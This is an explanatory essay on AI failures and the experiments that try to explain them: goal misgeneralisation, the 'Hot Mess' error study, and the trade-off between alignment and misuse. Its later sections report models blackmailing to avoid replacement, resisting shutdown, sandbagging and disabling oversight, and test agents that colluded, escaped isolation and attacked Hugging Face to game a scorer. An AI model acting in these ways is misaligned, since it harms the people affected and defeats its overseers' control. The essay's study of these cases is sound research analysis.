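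These definitions sort threat models, but they don't work well for single events because nearly every system is competent at some tasks and incompetent at others. The app in the ski-resort jam was good at steering drivers around a collision and bad at keeping track of how many it had diverted, so both definitions seem to cover the jam. The capability test at least shows what each ability contributed. Better counting would probably have prevented the jam, and more persuasive directions would have made it worse.

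Jha and colleagues argue that the fear of AI systems taking control from humans is always a fear of competence, while harm to society can come from either competence or incompetence. They attribute harm from predictive policing to incompetence when the software has learned shallow or biased associations from its data. They attribute harm from recommender systems that maximise clicks and foster addiction to competence, because these systems do what their developers asked.

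The distinction matters because fixing incompetence can increase the danger from competence. Researchers who worry about misinformation want language models to make fewer false statements, but those who worry about an AI takeover may object that the same work makes the models more competent, and perhaps better at scheming against their overseers or at deliberately doing badly in safety tests. Jha and colleagues propose this effect as a question for experiments and don't claim to have measured it.

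Facial recognition is a more immediate example. Researchers found racial bias in several classifiers, including one from IBM, which has tested facial recognition software within the New York police. More varied training data would reduce false matches, but it would not address concerns about what the police would do with software that works.

### Goal misgeneralisation

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) wanted to show that a system can keep its skills in a new setting and still do the wrong thing. They trained an agent to play CoinRun, with a reward of 10 for reaching the coin and nothing for anything else. The training levels differed in layout, but the coin was always next to the wall at the right-hand end. When the researchers moved the coin to a random place, the agent still dodged the enemies and obstacles, but it ran past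 the coin to the wall.

Langosco and colleagues contrast goal misgeneralisation of this kind with a capability failure, in which the agent dies or gets stuck. The agent's jumping and dodging in effect serve as a control within each run. A general breakdown would have impaired them as well as the pursuit of the coin, but the agent still jumped and dodged well.

The control doesn't rule out a narrower fault. As Langosco and colleagues mention, an agent trained with the coin in a fixed place might not recognise it anywhere else. Such an agent would also run skilfully past it. But the practical consequence is much the same, since under either explanation more practice at dodging would only bring the agent to the wrong place more reliably.

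Even if the agent had a wrong goal, its behaviour in the first test doesn't show whether it was heading for the wall or simply moving right. The researchers therefore made the end wall permeable. The agent reached it 114 times, and each time it went through and continued to the right. But the part of the agent that estimates future reward gave its highest estimates just before the wall, so it had learned a different substitute for the coin from the part that chooses actions.

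In another experiment, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze and then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It went to the gem in 89% of 102 trials. Whether this was a mistake depends on whether the designers cared about the colour or the shape, and nothing in the training had distinguished the two.

The researchers also tried to quantify the contrast between a wrong goal and a lost skill. On a small grid, they calculated how probable an agent's path would be if the agent were heading for some goal and if it were following an arbitrary rule. They put the probability of being goal-directed at 0.9999 for an agent that went to the goal's old location, and at about 0.07 for one that had memorised a single route and was lost when its starting point moved. They acknowledge that the calculation quickly becomes intractable for larger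 systems.

The CoinRun agent's problem was easy to fix once somebody had found it. Placing the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels greatly improved the results. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) replicated the failure and found that agents trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost fifth of the level could find coins anywhere. *CoinRun* (2023) reports success with a training method called ACE, in which the agent kept learning on levels with moved coins but received no reward information there.

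The CoastRunners agent, an example of reward hacking, did very well by the reward OpenAI gave it, so the reward needed changing. The CoinRun agent, an example of goal misgeneralisation, did badly by its reward when the coin moved, and the remedy was to change the training levels. Making either agent more skilful would not have been enough.

### Consistent and erratic errors

The CoinRun agent made much the same mistake in one level after another, whereas other systems go wrong in a different way each time. Statisticians separate these patterns by splitting a system's error into two parts. Suppose a system answers one question many times. Let t be the right answer, x the system's answer on a particular attempt, and x̄ its average answer. Then:

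E[(x − t)²] = (x̄ − t)² + E[(x − x̄)²]

E means the average over attempts. The left side is the error. The first term on the right is the square of the bias, which measures how far the average answer is from the correct one. The second is the variance, which measures how much the answers vary from one attempt to the next.

Suppose a company tests two navigation apps on ten journeys, running each journey ten times under the same conditions. The right decision is always to stay on the main road. We write 0 if an app stays there and 1 if it takes the residential street. One app, the consistent one, takes the residential street on every run of one journey and never on the other nine. The other, the erratic one, takes it on one run in ten for every journey.

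| App | Wrong runs | Bias², summed over journeys | Variance, summed over journeys | Variance as a share of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistent | 10 of 100 | 1 | 0 | 0% |
| Erratic | 10 of 100 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 90% |

For the erratic app, the average answer on each of the ten journeys is 0.1, so its squared bias is 0.01 and its variance is 0.09. Both apps are wrong 10% of the time, but they need different remedies. If the company ran the erratic app three times for each journey and took the majority decision, the error rate would fall to 2.8%, provided the runs were independent. The consistent app would still be wrong 10% of the time, because all three runs would agree.

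### *The Hot Mess of AI*

In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) use the last column of this table to study how AI systems fail. They define a model's error-incoherence as its total variance divided by its total error over a set of questions. This ratio is 0 if all the errors are consistent and 1 if they are all due to variation. They associate bias with the consistent pursuit of a wrong goal, and variance with failures more like industrial accidents.

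Statisticians usually estimate bias and variance by training a model several times. Hägele and colleagues instead kept the trained model fixed and asked it the same question repeatedly, usually at least 30 times, with different random seeds. For multiple-choice questions they also varied the worked examples in the prompt, and used a version of the formula for probabilities:

error = D(y ‖ f̄) + E[D(f̄ ‖ f)]

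Here y puts all the probability on the right answer, f is the model's probabilities on one attempt, and f̄ is their average over attempts (a normalised geometric mean). D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. The first term again measures bias and the second variance.

The models tested were Anthropic's Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and several sizes of Qwen3, up to 32 billion parameters. The tasks included GPQA, a set of difficult science questions; MMLU, a test of general knowledge; and SWE-bench, in which models repair real software. The models also answered questions about safety, such as how they would respond to being disconnected.

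The clearest result comes from Hägele and colleagues, who found that every model's error-incoherence was higher on questions that took longer reasoning. Models reason longer about harder questions, so difficulty might explain this. To control for difficulty, the researchers split the attempts at each GPQA question into a shorter and a longer half. Accuracy was similar in both, but the longer half was substantially more incoherent. They found the same for SWE-bench when they split attempts by the number of actions.

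The results for model size are mixed. Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors on both easy and hard MMLU questions. Their remaining errors became more consistent on the easy questions but more erratic on the hardest ones, although Hägele and colleagues describe the latter trend as noisy. They also trained small models of different sizes to imitate a program that minimises a mathematical function step by step. Bias fell faster than variance as model size increased, which they take to mean that the models learned the right objective sooner than they learned to pursue it steadily.

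Some changes made errors more consistent. A larger reasoning budget slightly reduced error-incoherence in every model except Sonnet 4. Averaging several of o4-mini's answers reduced variance in proportion to the number of answers but did not change bias, much like the majority decision in the invented example. But a system acting in the world often can't average over several attempts, because it can't undo one before making the next.

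In a blog post about their paper, Hägele and colleagues say that as tasks get harder, failures become "increasingly dominated by incoherence rather than systematic misalignment". In the paper, they predict that future AI systems will sometimes cause industrial accidents but are less likely to pursue a misaligned goal consistently. They make an exception for goals that developers specify badly. If the training objective is wrong, more capable models would pursue it more accurately, so the resulting bias could come to dominate the error.

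### Objections to the measure

Readers on the forum LessWrong objected to both the measure and the conclusions. In *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, the user RobertM argues that the larger models were no less coherent than the smaller ones in most of the experiments. For Gemma 3, another family of models, incoherence fell as model size increased on four of the five groups of MMLU questions.

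RobertM's main complaint is about the word "incoherent". A rock is perfectly coherent by this definition. A model with a variance of one thousandth and a bias of one millionth is almost completely incoherent, although it hardly ever errs. If an earlier version of the erratic app took the residential street on half the runs of every journey, variance made up 50% of its error. When the company cut the error rate to 10%, that share rose to 90%, so the definition misleadingly rates the improved app as more incoherent.

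One of the paper's researchers replied that the term had caused a lot of confusion, that "cross-sample error-consistency" would be more precise, and that some of the writing had overstated the implications for alignment. The revised paper uses the better term "error-incoherence" throughout, but its abstract still predicts less consistent pursuit of misaligned goals.

*another short critique of the anthropic hot mess paper* questions the result about reasoning length. A long chain of plausible reasoning can perhaps justify more of the possible answers to a question than a short chain can. If so, answers in the longer half of the attempts would vary more because of the questions, whichever model answered them. The correlation would still hold, so a user could still treat long reasoning as a warning sign, but it would be weaker evidence about the models themselves.

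A third post, *the hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes*, proposes tests for what causes the erratic errors. A model may have read a warning and lost track of it, may never have looked for the danger, or may have understood the situation and chosen badly. An experimenter would test for the first kind of failure by repeating the warning just before the decision, and for the second by giving the model a way to ask for more information. Failures that persisted after both changes would count as bad choices. The post predicts that these will be a small minority, but nobody has yet reported the experiment there.

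These are good repair tests in principle, but repeating a warning also emphasises it, which might improve the behaviour of a model that remembered the warning but gave it too little weight. The experimenter would then mistake a bad choice for a lapse of memory. She could check for this by repeating an irrelevant part of the instructions instead, and by asking the model to state the warning.

### From consistency to aims

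Even if the measurements are right and a system's errors are consistent, we can't conclude that it has a wrong goal. The stale feed in case B sends drivers the same wrong way on every run until somebody refreshes it. All of that error is bias, but the cause is a fault. RobertM similarly argues that the small models that imitated the mathematical program were biased because they lacked ability, so their bias is weak evidence about misaligned goals. The capability test separates these causes better than the measure of consistency does, because bias due to inability should shrink as the system improves, whereas bias due to a wrong goal should remain or grow.

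Erratic behaviour doesn't show that a system lacks a goal either, because a capable system may have several ways of reaching one. For example, an app might always divert drivers from the main road but choose at random among four equally quick side streets. If we record only whether each driver left the main road, the error is the same every time and error-incoherence is 0. If we record which of the five roads each driver took, with a 1 for that road and 0 for the others, the squared error is 2 on every run, of which 0.75 is variance, so error-incoherence is 0.375 even though the app hasn't changed. To find a hidden goal, we therefore have to guess which outcomes it concerns before measuring whether they vary.

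A system might also vary its behaviour to hide its goal. RobertM objects that the paper basically assumes this doesn't happen, and none of its tasks seems designed to detect it.

A system also does not have to be highly competent or coherent to do harm through bad aims. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung discuss an AI system that has no single overriding goal and relies on many rules of thumb, each triggered in different circumstances. They argue against taking reassurance from this, because such a system can still respond to incentives. If seeking power was useful in training, some of its rules of thumb may lead it to seek power. Few humans have a consistent set of goals, yet many would probably take control over others if they could do so securely.

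Weakness usually limits the damage, since a poor planner with a bad aim will often fail, and its failures may look harmless enough to ignore. The capability test is useful here because it directs attention to what would happen if a better planner had the same aim. A developer who sees only odd mistakes may try to fix them by making the system more capable, which is the wrong fix if the mistakes were clumsy attempts at something nobody wanted.

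### Alignment and misuse

Making a system more capable can therefore reduce the harm from its faults and increase the harm from its aims. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung argue that correcting those aims may increase a different risk, since a system that reliably does what people want will also do it for people who want something terrible. They focus on artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as future AI that is superior to humans at virtually every cognitive task. A misaligned AGI may take power from humanity, and a small group could use an aligned one to do the same.

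The philosopher Simon Friederich supports the second half of this dilemma by arguing that completely aligned AGI, by definition, tries to do whatever its operators want. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung think this argument is too quick, because it depends on whose goals the system shares. An AGI that shared the goals of everyone with moral standing would leave no outsiders for its operators to harm. Operators also can't easily direct an AGI through a long and complicated plan if it shares their present goals but doesn't adjust when those goals change.

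The best-known technique developers use to make models helpful, honest and harmless is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and training makes highly rated answers more likely. Helpfulness and honesty make a model more useful to a malicious user, and a little further training can remove the harmlessness that should protect against misuse. A related technique, constitutional AI, replaces much of the human feedback with feedback from a model. Its developers warned that the technique makes it easier to train "pernicious systems".

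Under the tests, a catastrophe of this kind resembles case C. It would not happen with an ordinary user, so the misuse is a but-for cause. But according to Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, the malicious user probably couldn't have got the system to carry out his plan if it had not been aligned at all. If so, the alignment is also a but-for cause, even though it works as its developers intended.

The trade-off also affects the seemingly uncontroversial safety measure of building systems that let people correct them. Someone who can correct a system's goals can also replace them with worse ones. An autonomous system with a firm goal of resisting misuse would be harder to exploit, but more dangerous if its other goals were wrong.

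Some safety measures don't have this drawback. Robustness research aims to keep a system's behaviour stable on unusual or hostile inputs, and Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung see no comparably direct way for it to help a malicious user. They are even more hopeful about governance, since slowing a race between companies or requiring outsiders to assess a system before its release could reduce both risks. Publishing a model's weights is harder to judge, because it lets more people misuse the model but also helps independent safety researchers and spreads power. They admit that they examined only a few techniques and that the argument is necessarily speculative.

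The philosopher Inchul Yum made a stronger claim in 2024, that progress on alignment would probably make the world less safe overall. In *Is Alignment Unsafe?*, Kirk-Giannini objects first that Yum left out the baseline. Yum listed good and bad outcomes of aligned AI, such as better cancer detection and more surveillance, and judged that the bad ones outweighed the good. But most of these would come about through ordinary progress in AI whether or not anybody solved the alignment problem. Kirk-Giannini says the right baseline is a world in which AI research continues at its normal rate without the alignment strategy, and only the differences from that world count for or against the strategy. This is a removal test applied to a research programme.

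Kirk-Giannini also points out that Yum's list omits a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI, which is the main thing alignment research aims to prevent. Yum had suggested that misaligned systems tend to produce chaotic results that are often harmless, such as a name garbled by translation software. Kirk-Giannini replies that people who fear misalignment are worried about advanced systems that competently do something nobody intended, not about simple systems producing chaotic results. Yum's examples are harms from incompetence, so they are weak evidence about harms from competence.

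These objections are weaker against Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung's argument, which includes the risk of a takeover and doesn't claim that alignment makes the world less safe on balance. Kirk-Giannini accepts that there may be difficult trade-offs between the risks of takeover and misuse, but the size of those trade-offs remains in dispute. Deciding whether to use a particular alignment technique requires knowing how much it lowers the risk of a takeover and how much it raises the risk of misuse, and neither paper gives an estimate of either.

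## Experiments and incident investigations on language models

An experimenter can put a language model through the same scenario hundreds of times, changing one condition between batches, because the model, unlike the commuter, doesn't remember earlier runs. If the harmful act disappears when a condition is removed, that condition was a cause of it.

### Changing one condition

A model may respond differently each time it receives the same prompt, so experimenters compare rates. Let H(1) be the proportion of runs with the harmful act when the condition is present, and H(0) the proportion when it is absent. The condition's average effect is H(1) − H(0). This usually doesn't show what caused the act in any one run, as with Ann and the aspirin. But if H(0) is zero, the lower limit on the probability of causation, 1 − H(0)/H(1), is 100%, so in every run where the act occurred with the condition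 present, it would not have occurred without the condition.

Even when we know that a condition changed a model's behavior, we may not know why. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025) describes an experiment in which researchers told a model that its goal was to advance mathematical research and gave it questions to answer. In some runs, they added that they would not deploy the model if it got more than half the questions right. The model did worse in those runs. It may have had a motive, underperforming so that it would be deployed and could pursue its goal. It may have taken the added sentence as a hint that the researchers wanted wrong answers, and followed what it took to be an instruction. Or the extra text may have confused it.

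Further changes can distinguish these explanations. If the model had a motive, its score should recover when the researchers remove the goal and keep the warning about deployment. If it was following what it took to be an instruction, its score should recover when they say plainly that they want correct answers. If it was confused, an irrelevant sentence of the same length should lower its score as much. The model wrote in its reasoning that it needed to underperform, which is evidence against confusion but fits both of the other explanations.

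### Blackmail and the threat of replacement

Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025) is the best-known experiment of this kind. It gave sixteen models from several companies access to email at fictional firms, usually with a business goal to pursue. In one scenario, the model reads that an executive is having an affair and is about to shut the model down and replace it. The model can let him go ahead or blackmail him by threatening to expose the affair. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed him in 96% of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%.

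The researchers varied whether the model's goal conflicted with the firm's new direction and whether the model was threatened with replacement. Without either pressure, the models behaved harmlessly, with one exception. With the threat alone, many still blackmailed Kyle. In a second scenario, where the model could leak confidential documents to a competitor, a goal conflict alone was also enough to produce harm.

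In one version of the threat, the replacement would pursue the same goal as the original model. This resembles the formal tests for intention, in which we secure an outcome in advance and see whether the agent still acts. A model that cared only about its assigned goal would have had little reason to blackmail anyone, because its successor would carry on the work. Blackmail still occurred in this version, which suggests that some models put weight on their own survival or that they were acting out a familiar story about a threatened machine, though the comparison doesn't show which.

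Changing the instructions gave a different result in an informal test by Wyatt Walls, which the blogger thezvi passes on in *Tales of Agentic Misalignment*. The test suggested that the self-preservation depended on one line of the prompt, about the model's ability to continue pursuing its goals. Walls wrote that one possible response is that the line was a fairly obvious hint. But if removing either the line or the threat stops the blackmail, both are but-for causes even if the line was a hint, just as the stale feed and the shortcut preference both are in case B. Walls also worried that many real-world prompts will be just as badly thought out.

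The options available to the models also mattered. According to Fortune (2025), Anthropic's researchers stressed that they had "forced models into binary choices between failure and harm". A model that blackmailed Kyle when the only alternative was failure might have appealed to his manager if it could. The rates of 80% and 96% therefore describe what the models did when limited to those two choices, and we can't infer from them how often the models would blackmail anyone at an ordinary firm.

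*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how researchers at Anthropic later looked for the origin of the behaviour. In one experiment, they kept the scenario the same but varied the training, putting a small model through a reduced version of Anthropic's usual alignment training. The rate of harmful acts fell only slightly and levelled off early, which suggests that more of the same training would not have removed the behaviour. Anthropic concluded that its usual alignment training had been sufficient for models that mostly chat with people, but not for models that use tools to carry out tasks.

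Different training apparently reduced the score on the evaluation from 96% to zero. The Next Web (2026) reports that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5, released in October 2025, has scored zero, and that Anthropic credits new training data. But Anthropic had also experimented with training on examples in which a model resists temptations similar to those in the evaluation. A model trained this way might score zero because its aims have changed or because it has learned how to behave in this kind of story, and only tests in unfamiliar scenarios can distinguish the two.

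In the summer of 2026, Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog described new simulations with models from six developers, including the company's own Claude Mythos Preview. The researchers were looking for serious misbehaviour. Such a search can help with prevention by finding conditions under which a model does harm, but it doesn't show how often those conditions arise.

### The dispute over shutdown

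Palisade Research, a non-profit organisation, used a simpler scenario to study whether models resist being shut down. A model solves a series of maths problems and runs a command to get each new one. Partway through, it learns that the next command will shut it down. If it still answers later problems, the researchers count it as having resisted.

Palisade's paper, *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs*, covers more than 100,000 trials across thirteen models. Several leading models, including Grok 4, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, sometimes subverted the shutdown mechanism and finished their tasks. In the most extreme case, a model interfered with shutdown in 97% of trials despite an explicit instruction not to.

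The models might have been trying to stay switched on, trying to finish the problems, or misunderstanding which instruction took priority. Each explanation predicts how the models would respond to two changes in the scenario.

| Explanation | Shutdown comes after the last problem | Prompt says that shutdown takes priority |
|---|---|---|
| Aim of staying switched on | resistance continues | resistance may continue |
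| Aim of finishing the task | resistance stops | resistance may continue |
| Unclear instructions | resistance stops | resistance stops |

Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda made both changes in Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* They read Gemini 2.5 Pro's reasoning and concluded that the model was making a misguided attempt to complete what it took to be its main goal. When they stated in the prompt that complying with shutdown took priority, the model stopped resisting. The same clarification worked on OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini. When they asked models to shut down after finishing the task, the models always complied.

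That last result is strong evidence against a general aim of staying switched on, at least in this scenario. Palisade's researchers agreed, and replied that they had never claimed to have found a survival drive. They had explained the behavior as a drive to complete tasks, which the reanalysis supports. They disagreed about the clarified instructions. In their own trials, some of OpenAI's reasoning models still often resisted shutdown after being told that allowing it took priority over all other instructions.

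The two teams may have got different results because small differences in the prompt can have large effects. Palisade found that models were less likely to obey the shutdown instruction when it was in the system prompt, where developers put their standing instructions, than when it was in the user's message. This is surprising, because developers generally want models to give the system prompt more authority. It also shows that testing a single clarified prompt can miss much about how models behave.

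Even if a clarification removes all the resistance, the original instruction may not have been ambiguous. The model may have interpreted it correctly but given more weight to finishing the problems until someone insisted. Experimenters could check by showing the model the original prompt in a separate run and asking what it should do if the shutdown message arrives. If it answers correctly there but resists in the task, confusion is a poor explanation for the resistance.

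The dispute is partly about how far the experimental results generalise. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026), a philosophical assessment, distinguishes the claim that some leading systems resist shutdown in some situations from the much stronger claim that, without substantial intervention, some future systems will resist it when their acts would lead to existential catastrophe. The experiments bear directly on the first claim but give limited support to the second, because a model that finishes a maths quiz against instructions may behave differently when lives are at stake. The assessment adds that most of the results for twelve of Palisade's thirteen models could reasonably count as evidence against widespread resistance.

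### Chimpanzees, anecdotes and controls

Summerfield and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute compare research on AI scheming with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes. They use "scheming" to mean the covert and strategic pursuit of misaligned goals. The ape researchers were excited by a remarkable hypothesis, relied on anecdotes and never said clearly what would count as evidence against it.

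A chimpanzee called Washoe signed "water bird" on first seeing a swan. To know whether she had invented a phrase or made two signs that happened to fit, we would need to know how often she made pairs that meant nothing, but the researchers mostly noted down the impressive ones. The psychologist Herbert Terrace recorded every exchange between his chimpanzee, Nim, and the trainers. He found from the recordings that the trainers had been unconsciously prompting Nim's signs. He also proposed that Nim produced long strings of signs by signing almost at random until somebody gave him what he wanted.

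Summerfield and colleagues think studies of scheming have similar weaknesses. In one experiment, researchers at Apollo Research told a model to achieve its goal "at all costs" and that nothing else mattered, then let it discover that its developers wanted something different. Some models disabled an oversight mechanism. The researchers called this scheming, but a model that simply follows the most emphatic instruction in its prompt would do the same. They also ran a control with an ordinary statement of the goal, and reported that models still schemed in rare instances. The emphatic wording therefore seems to explain much of the behaviour, but not all of it. Summerfield and colleagues also distinguish a capability, which a model may show when instructed, from a propensity, which is its tendency to do the same thing without instructions.

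They are also wary of treating a model's written reasoning as a record of its motives. Their review includes a good counterfactual test of that assumption, in which researchers gave models multiple-choice questions with or without a hint about the right answer. The hint often caused a model to switch to the suggested answer, but the model's reasoning mentioned relying on the hint in only 20–30% of cases. Some writers have seen this omission as an attempt to deceive, but it could equally be that written reasoning, in people as well as models, leaves out much of what produces an answer. Either way, changing the prompt let researchers identify a cause they would usually have missed by reading the reasoning.

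This criticism is less damaging to the blackmail and shutdown experiments than to some others. Anthropic ran versions without the threat or the conflict of goals, and Palisade varied the wording and position of the instruction. Palisade also ran over 100,000 trials, so chance isn't a plausible explanation for its main results. But more trials can't show whether we have named the models' behavior correctly. The reanalysis by Rajamanoharan and Nanda tested a more ordinary explanation, which is the kind of work Summerfield and colleagues were asking for.

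A model's motive matters to whoever has to prevent the next harm, even though it makes no difference to the victim. As The Next Web points out, Kyle receives the same blackmail letter whether the model wanted to survive or was imitating something that did. But a clearer instruction may be enough for a model that misread its prompt, and would do little about a model that understood it and had other aims.

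Summerfield and colleagues say they want better evidence because they take the risks seriously. Some newer evidence comes from outside experiments. After a volunteer who maintains matplotlib, a widely used plotting library, rejected code from an autonomous AI agent, the agent published a personal attack on him to make him reverse his decision. Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog rightly treats this as a real-world warning, but it is a single anecdote, and we can't explain it without knowing what the agent's owner had told it to do.

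### When a model suspects a test

In the blackmail experiment, Claude Opus 4 blackmailed Kyle in 55.1% of the runs in which it wrote in its reasoning that the situation was real, and in 6.5% of those in which it wrote that it was in an evaluation. This difference is a problem for the whole method, because experimenters want to know what a model would do under a real threat, but they observe its response to a fictional threat that it may have recognised as fictional.

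Suppose another model blackmails in 60% of runs in which it faces a threat it thinks is real, and never otherwise. If the threatening emails are melodramatic enough to make it suspect a test half the time, the experimenters will record blackmail in 30% of runs and underestimate the effect by half. The control runs, which contain no such emails, may arouse no suspicion. The experimenters intended to change only the threat, but they also changed how often the model believed the scenario.

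The error can also go the other way, because a model that recognises a story about an AI with a secret to exploit might play the part and blackmail more often than it would in a real office. The figures for Claude Opus 4 suggest that this wasn't the main effect for that model. But the experimenters didn't control whether the model believed the situation was real, so the runs in which it called the situation real may have differed in other ways. A model already heading towards blackmail may also be more likely to write about the stakes as if they were real.

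Researchers can check whether suspicion of being tested changes a model's behavior by making the scenario more or less realistic while keeping the threat the same. If the harmful act becomes more common as the scenario becomes more convincing, the original rate was probably too low. Adding "this is not a test" to the prompt doesn't solve the problem, because a tester would write that too. Summerfield and colleagues cite a study in which researchers showed models a transcript and asked whether it came from an evaluation. The models distinguished evaluations from ordinary conversations very well, but they may not consider the question unless someone asks.

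Recognizing a test doesn't always make a model more careful. In the largest incident of 2026, the agents recognized that they were being evaluated and attacked a real company to pass the evaluation.

### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. On 26 August, OpenAI published a technical report, and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, published its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR had sent two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research to work at OpenAI's offices for six days.

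The evaluation, ExploitGym, measures how well an agent can attack software through one specified weakness. OpenAI intended the agents to work separately and without open access to the internet. About 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. About 95% of the agents involved used a research model that OpenAI had never intended to release, and nearly all the others used the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol.

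No human had told OpenAI's models to breach Hugging Face's systems. The instructions said an agent must use only the specified weakness and would fail if it used any other approach. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full abilities, but Hugging Face's chief executive told reporters he strongly believed OpenAI had no malicious intent, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. This wasn't misuse under Google DeepMind's narrow definition.

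The agents received requests from one another, and METR notes that they may have treated these as instructions. OpenAI had trained its models to collaborate in some settings. But when METR looked at 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, only 25 mentioned a direct assignment or a division of labour among their reasons.

Misunderstanding the limits of the task does not explain the attack either. METR found that agents often wrote that their actions were out of bounds, and it found none that thought the attack was part of the exercise. One reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Another decided that the activity was malicious and did not take part. A few considered alerting a human, but METR found no agent that tried.

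Early accounts of the agents' aim differ from METR's. Fortune (2026) reported that the agents were looking for answers to the evaluation in Hugging Face's datasets, and OpenAI also says they were looking for solutions. METR found that 89 of the 100 agents were interested in solutions or records of earlier attempts, but 97 were interested in information about the program that would score them. About 60 seemed to be motivated mainly by the scorer and about 30 by solutions or records. This matters for prevention because hiding the answers would not deter an agent that was trying to learn how the scorer worked.

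These numbers may be unreliable because GPT-5.6 Sol produced the classifications and METR's researchers didn't have time to inspect them closely. The researchers found that the model often adopted the point of view of the agents whose records it was reading, and they couldn't rule out that it had misled them. The classifications also depend on written reasoning, which usually left out a cause of the answer in the experiment with hints.

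### What investigators tested and what they inferred

The agents had worked out how to produce the correct answer to any task without doing the task. They were interested in the scorer because they mistakenly thought it would check the record of their work and reject an answer they had obtained improperly. METR believes OpenAI had no such check, so the agents could have submitted the answers and received full marks.

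The formal tests for intention require asking what the agents would have done if their marks had been guaranteed. Many would presumably have left Hugging Face alone. But 66 of the 100 also mentioned a broader interest in shared tools or access, and 44 were exploring opportunistically, so some might have carried on. Nobody ran this test. METR had no access to the research model, which OpenAI had deactivated and closed even to its own researchers.

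The investigators had better evidence about other conditions, though little of it comes from a controlled experiment.

| Condition changed | Evidence | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary product instructions and software | new experiment | compromise of outside systems can fall more than a hundredfold |
| Automatic review of risky actions | reviewer applied to records of the incident | it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions |
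| A task that some model has solved | comparison between tasks | such tasks seldom came up on the message board |
| Less reasoning allowed | comparison between settings | fewer agents joined the message board |
| Known security fault repaired | OpenAI's repair before the attack | agents found another way |
| No belief in a check by the scorer | inference only | not known |

The experiment in the first row comes closest to a removal test on the set-up. OpenAI measured how often models compromised systems outside their task during ExploitGym, comparing the bare research arrangement with the system prompt and supporting software that its customers use. The effect is very large, but OpenAI calls the result preliminary, and it changed the prompt and the software together, so we can't tell which one mattered. The experiment may have used other models, because OpenAI had closed the research model.

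The automatic reviewer examined old records, so the agents could not respond to it. When it flagged an action, that showed it would have detected the action at the time, but not what the agents would have done if it had blocked them. They might have given up, or they might have looked for another way, as they often did when ordinary security checks blocked them.

ExploitGym has 898 tasks, and no model OpenAI tested had solved 198 of them, or 22%. Yet 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board came from this group. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed there as one that some model had solved. If the two groups were otherwise alike, the limits on the probability of causation would imply that at least 98% of the unsolved tasks on the board would not have been discussed there if they had been solvable.

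One complication is that an unsolved task isn't necessarily impossible. ExploitGym's developers estimate that 30–40% of the targets can't be attacked through the specified weakness, but only 22% remain unsolved. So either the estimate is too high or models have solved some tasks by an unintended route. Another complication is that the agents influenced one another. An agent with a solvable task might never have thought of joining if others with impossible tasks hadn't already built the message board. Comparing tasks therefore can't show what would have happened if every task had been solvable, just as switching one driver's app can't show what would happen if the company removed the shortcut preference for everyone.

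OpenAI also unintentionally carried out a repair test. On 5 and 6 July, after agents in an earlier run had gained control of an internal service, OpenAI closed the route they had used and replaced the service, which erased their messages. Cyber evaluations resumed on 7 July. By 8 July, agents had found a new way to communicate and a different weakness that gave them access to the internet. The fault that OpenAI repaired was therefore not a but-for cause of the later attack. The other faults might not have been either, if the agents would have found replacements for those too.

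Replacing the service also left the model unchanged. OpenAI had trained the research model while agents could already exchange messages and reach the internet in unintended ways. OpenAI reviewed the training records and found that models sometimes received a reward after cheating or going outside their task, and that this behaviour became more common as training continued. This resembles the experiment on X's feed, where the algorithm's effect persisted after the researchers switched it off. To measure how much the training contributed, OpenAI would have to train the model again without those rewards.

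The Decoder reports that METR had called for investigators to ask whether misbehaviour can be traced to particular training runs, whether the planned remedies would address its causes, and whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. OpenAI and METR agreed to leave all three questions out of METR's own investigation. METR also agreed to let OpenAI remove non-public information from METR's report, but says that OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions except where noted in the report.

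OpenAI attributes the incident to an unusual combination of impossible tasks, models that persisted for long periods, and messages between agents. The persistence is a feature that is valuable in most work, whereas the impossible tasks were a fault in the evaluation. If both were necessary and neither was enough alone, the incident has the structure of case B. The models' conduct was also a malfunction relative to what OpenAI intended, and OpenAI's summary describes it as misaligned with the goals of the assigned tasks. It is less clear whether the conduct was a malfunction relative to the trained objective, because the training had rewarded some similar conduct.

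Some human decisions could also have gone differently. On 27 June, a security alert led OpenAI's staff to an evaluation whose agents were exchanging messages and probing the network, and the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop it. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) lists this kind of missed signal among the report's main findings. The July attack came from one of these evaluations, so we can infer that stopping them all until OpenAI understood the behaviour would almost certainly have prevented it.

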